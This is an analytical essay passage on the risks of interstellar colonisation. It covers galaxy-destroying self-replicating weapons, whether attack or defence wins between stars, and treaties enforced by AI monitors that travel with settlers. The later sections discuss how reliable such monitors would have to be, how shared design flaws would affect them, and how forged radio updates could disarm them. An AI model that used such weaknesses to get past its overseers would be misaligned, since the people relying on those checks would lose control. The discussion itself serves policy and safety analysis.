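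Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, also concludes that spreading out could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. In a journal article of the same year, Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many species with their own cultures, politics and religions. They would live in the condition that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described, in which rivals with no common ruler are always fighting or afraid of having to. Ćirković wrote his paper as a reply, and makes several objections:

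- Aggression is a product of natural selection, and minds that no longer evolve that way would probably leave it behind.
- Plunder would not pay while billions of stars stood undefended.
- Separating all the stars of the Milky Way would take at least the energy of 3,000 suns converted entirely into power, so weapons that destroy galaxies are fantasy.
- Humanity will become more diverse even if it stays on Earth, where enemies can reach each other far more easily.

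The objection about aggression is the weakest, because none of the causes of war that Fearon describes requires the parties to be aggressive. The point about plunder holds until settlers have claimed most of the stars. The energy calculation rules out a single enormous explosion, but not self-copying machines that take one system at a time. Ćirković's argument about Earth is stronger, since keeping rivals on one planet does not end their rivalry.

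Stone argues that if weapons that spread everywhere are possible, one user among billions of star systems is enough to destroy a galactic civilisation, even if distant civilisations do not fear each other. He thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale. He puts the chance that self-replicating machines could destroy a galactic civilisation at 75%, and assumes he can name fewer than half of the dangers that exist.

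Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile replicators before they became too strong. He added that Stone's 50% for the most extreme physical disaster came from a survey about whether it could happen at all, and that the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone later explained that "probably" in his title meant just over 50%.

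The dispute is mainly about whether an unstoppable, self-spreading weapon is possible. If it is, and many independent systems can build it, the conclusion of Stone's arithmetic is very hard to avoid. If it isn't, having many systems protects humanity. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such a weapon is possible should put the chance of uncontrolled expansion ending in disaster at about 10%, which is a serious risk but far from certain doom.

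### Attack or defence between stars

*Interstellar war*, a Wikipedia article, describes an old disagreement about whether such wars would be worth fighting. Michael Hart thought them unlikely because the distances would make them take far more time and resources than wars on Earth. Robert Freitas replied that the energy would be trivial to a civilisation that used the whole output of a star. Freitas seems right about the energy. A billion-kilogram projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a third of a second.

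Hitting something useful is much harder. In a 2026 video, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two equally strong civilisations at technological maturity, each occupying a whole galaxy. The galaxies are neighbours, 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge considers three kinds of attack:

- Laser beams arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim using information that will be five million years out of date when the beam lands. Beams could destroy planets and anything built around a star, and would almost always miss habitats that change course at random.
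- Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target. But they travel more slowly than light, so a defender who sees the launch has about 250,000 years to prepare, and needs only to push each one slightly off course.
- Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They then have to fight an enemy whose industry is already there.

A defender that spreads out, keeps moving and watches for attacks would therefore survive, while the attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain.

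*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, accepts the conclusion but disputes several of the steps. It notes that a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide could not focus a beam on a small target in another galaxy. By the standard formula, the mirror's near-infrared beam would spread over about 60 million kilometres, and hitting a target a few hundred kilometres wide would take a mirror roughly 100 million kilometres across. The critique gives a mirror size at least a thousand times larger, which seems too high, but the objection still holds and helps the defender.

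According to the critique, deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10^20 joules, far more than a gentle nudge. But launching it takes about a million times as much energy, so the defender keeps a large advantage. The most damaging objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides. A civilisation with a long head start might overwhelm a younger one before the younger one had dispersed.

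Neighbouring stars offer much less protection than neighbouring galaxies. A projectile launched from Proxima at 90% of the speed of light would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch, and at 99% only 16 days after. A beam would still have trouble hitting targets that can change course. A habitat that unpredictably changed its speed by 10 metres per second could be 2.7 million kilometres from its expected position by the time a beam arrived. Planets cannot dodge, so a power whose machines were spread across many habitats might survive a war that killed everyone living on a planet.

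Stone believes attack always wins in the end, because someone will find a stronger weapon. Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to have the advantage. The published arguments favour a prepared defender across great distances, and less strongly between neighbouring stars. But they are theoretical estimates based on known physics, and they could all be wrong if someone found a weapon that spreads by itself.

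Wiblin concludes that large wars between galaxies would probably be irrational, and a Nautilus article on military theory argues that war in space would leave every side worse off. But ordinary wars also leave every side worse off, and rational powers still sometimes fight them. Spite or an irrevocable threat could start a war even against a strong defence.

Strong defences would also protect people who do harm. Aviel Parrack, replying to Stone, pointed out that if attacks cannot succeed, nobody can stop a distant settlement that practises torture. Outsiders also could not stop a settlement from developing a weapon that spreads everywhere, unless they already had something in place there.

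### Agreeing terms before departure

Ord has long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a common constitution. It would forbid them from attacking one another, preparing advanced weapons for such attacks, or improperly seizing territory. In reply to Stone, Buck Shlegeris suggested that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and enforce such laws.

The powers could negotiate these terms while they were still close enough to talk and to inspect each other's ships. Knowing which AI had left on each ship would also partly replace later inspections. Another reader suggested that distant civilisations could cooperate without communicating if each could predict the other accurately. A power that had examined a treaty-bound AI before departure would have a much better basis for predicting it, though it could not see whether someone had tampered with the AI since.

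Stone lists six requirements for a government that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters:

1. It travels with the settlers or ahead of them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
5. It has the power to stop that activity.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of them.

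He says that the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God". A ban on known weapons between settlements would require less but would still be demanding.

The monitors would need authority to act without permission from Earth, which would be hard to reconcile with the American and Chinese leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions. They would also need a share of each new settlement's industry. If a settlement doubled its output every year for twenty years and its monitor never grew, the monitor's strength relative to the settlement would fall about a millionfold.

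The monitors would also have to be extremely reliable. In the example with a billion systems, people attempt to use a spreading weapon about 1,000 times per century. To keep the total risk at 0.01% per century, the monitors could miss no more than one attempt in ten million. If they deterred most attempts, they could miss a larger share of the rest at the same total risk.

If every expedition used the same AI, they would all share any flaw in it, but using several designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets settlers build forbidden weapons. The chance that some settlements are unguarded is then 1% with one design and about 10% with ten. Variety is safer if the weapons do only local damage, because most systems would survive. If the damage can spread between systems, one badly guarded system is enough to endanger the rest,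 so a single design that everyone has tested thoroughly may be better.

The monitors would also have to learn about dangers that nobody knew of when the ships left. Earth could send updates by radio, but anyone able to forge one might disarm every monitor that received it. Requiring several distant systems to sign each update would make forgery harder but would also slow repairs. If systems at opposite ends of the galaxy had to agree, one exchange of messages would take about 200,000 years.

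Ord suggests ways to reduce the number of places that need such strict control. Some systems could hold only machines that collect energy. In others, people could live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds that keep them from affecting anything outside. If only 1,000 of the billion systems could cause a galaxy-wide disaster, a one-in-a-million chance per century in each would add up to 0.1%. The powers would have to keep the other systems harmless, and the people there would have to accept the limits on their freedom.

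Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until humanity has solved these problems. In 2025, he reported that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission was 2248. That forecast was for missions with humans aboard, and machines could leave much sooner. Finnveden expects very capable AIs to arrive well before interstellar settlement, leaving plenty of time to find good solutions.

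If every power delayed settling other stars, each would lose little, since a delay of 1,000 years is about 1% of the time light takes to cross the galaxy. But a power that waited alone could lose almost everything. When two powers leave Earth at the same speed, the first to leave reaches every star first, so a one-year lead could be enough to claim most of the galaxy if defenders can hold what they settle. A treaty to delay settlement would therefore have to divide the stars in advance, and its signatories would have to detect secret launches.

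Stone thinks later expeditions could probably catch up with early, slow ones and invite them to join. A ship travelling at 5% of the speed of light takes 85 years to reach Proxima, so one travelling at half the speed of light could leave 76 years later and arrive at about the same time. A fast ship would be harder to catch. If one left secretly for a star 20 light years away at 90% of the speed of light, and pursuers followed ten years later at 99%, they would arrive eight years after it, when the settlers might already have built defences.
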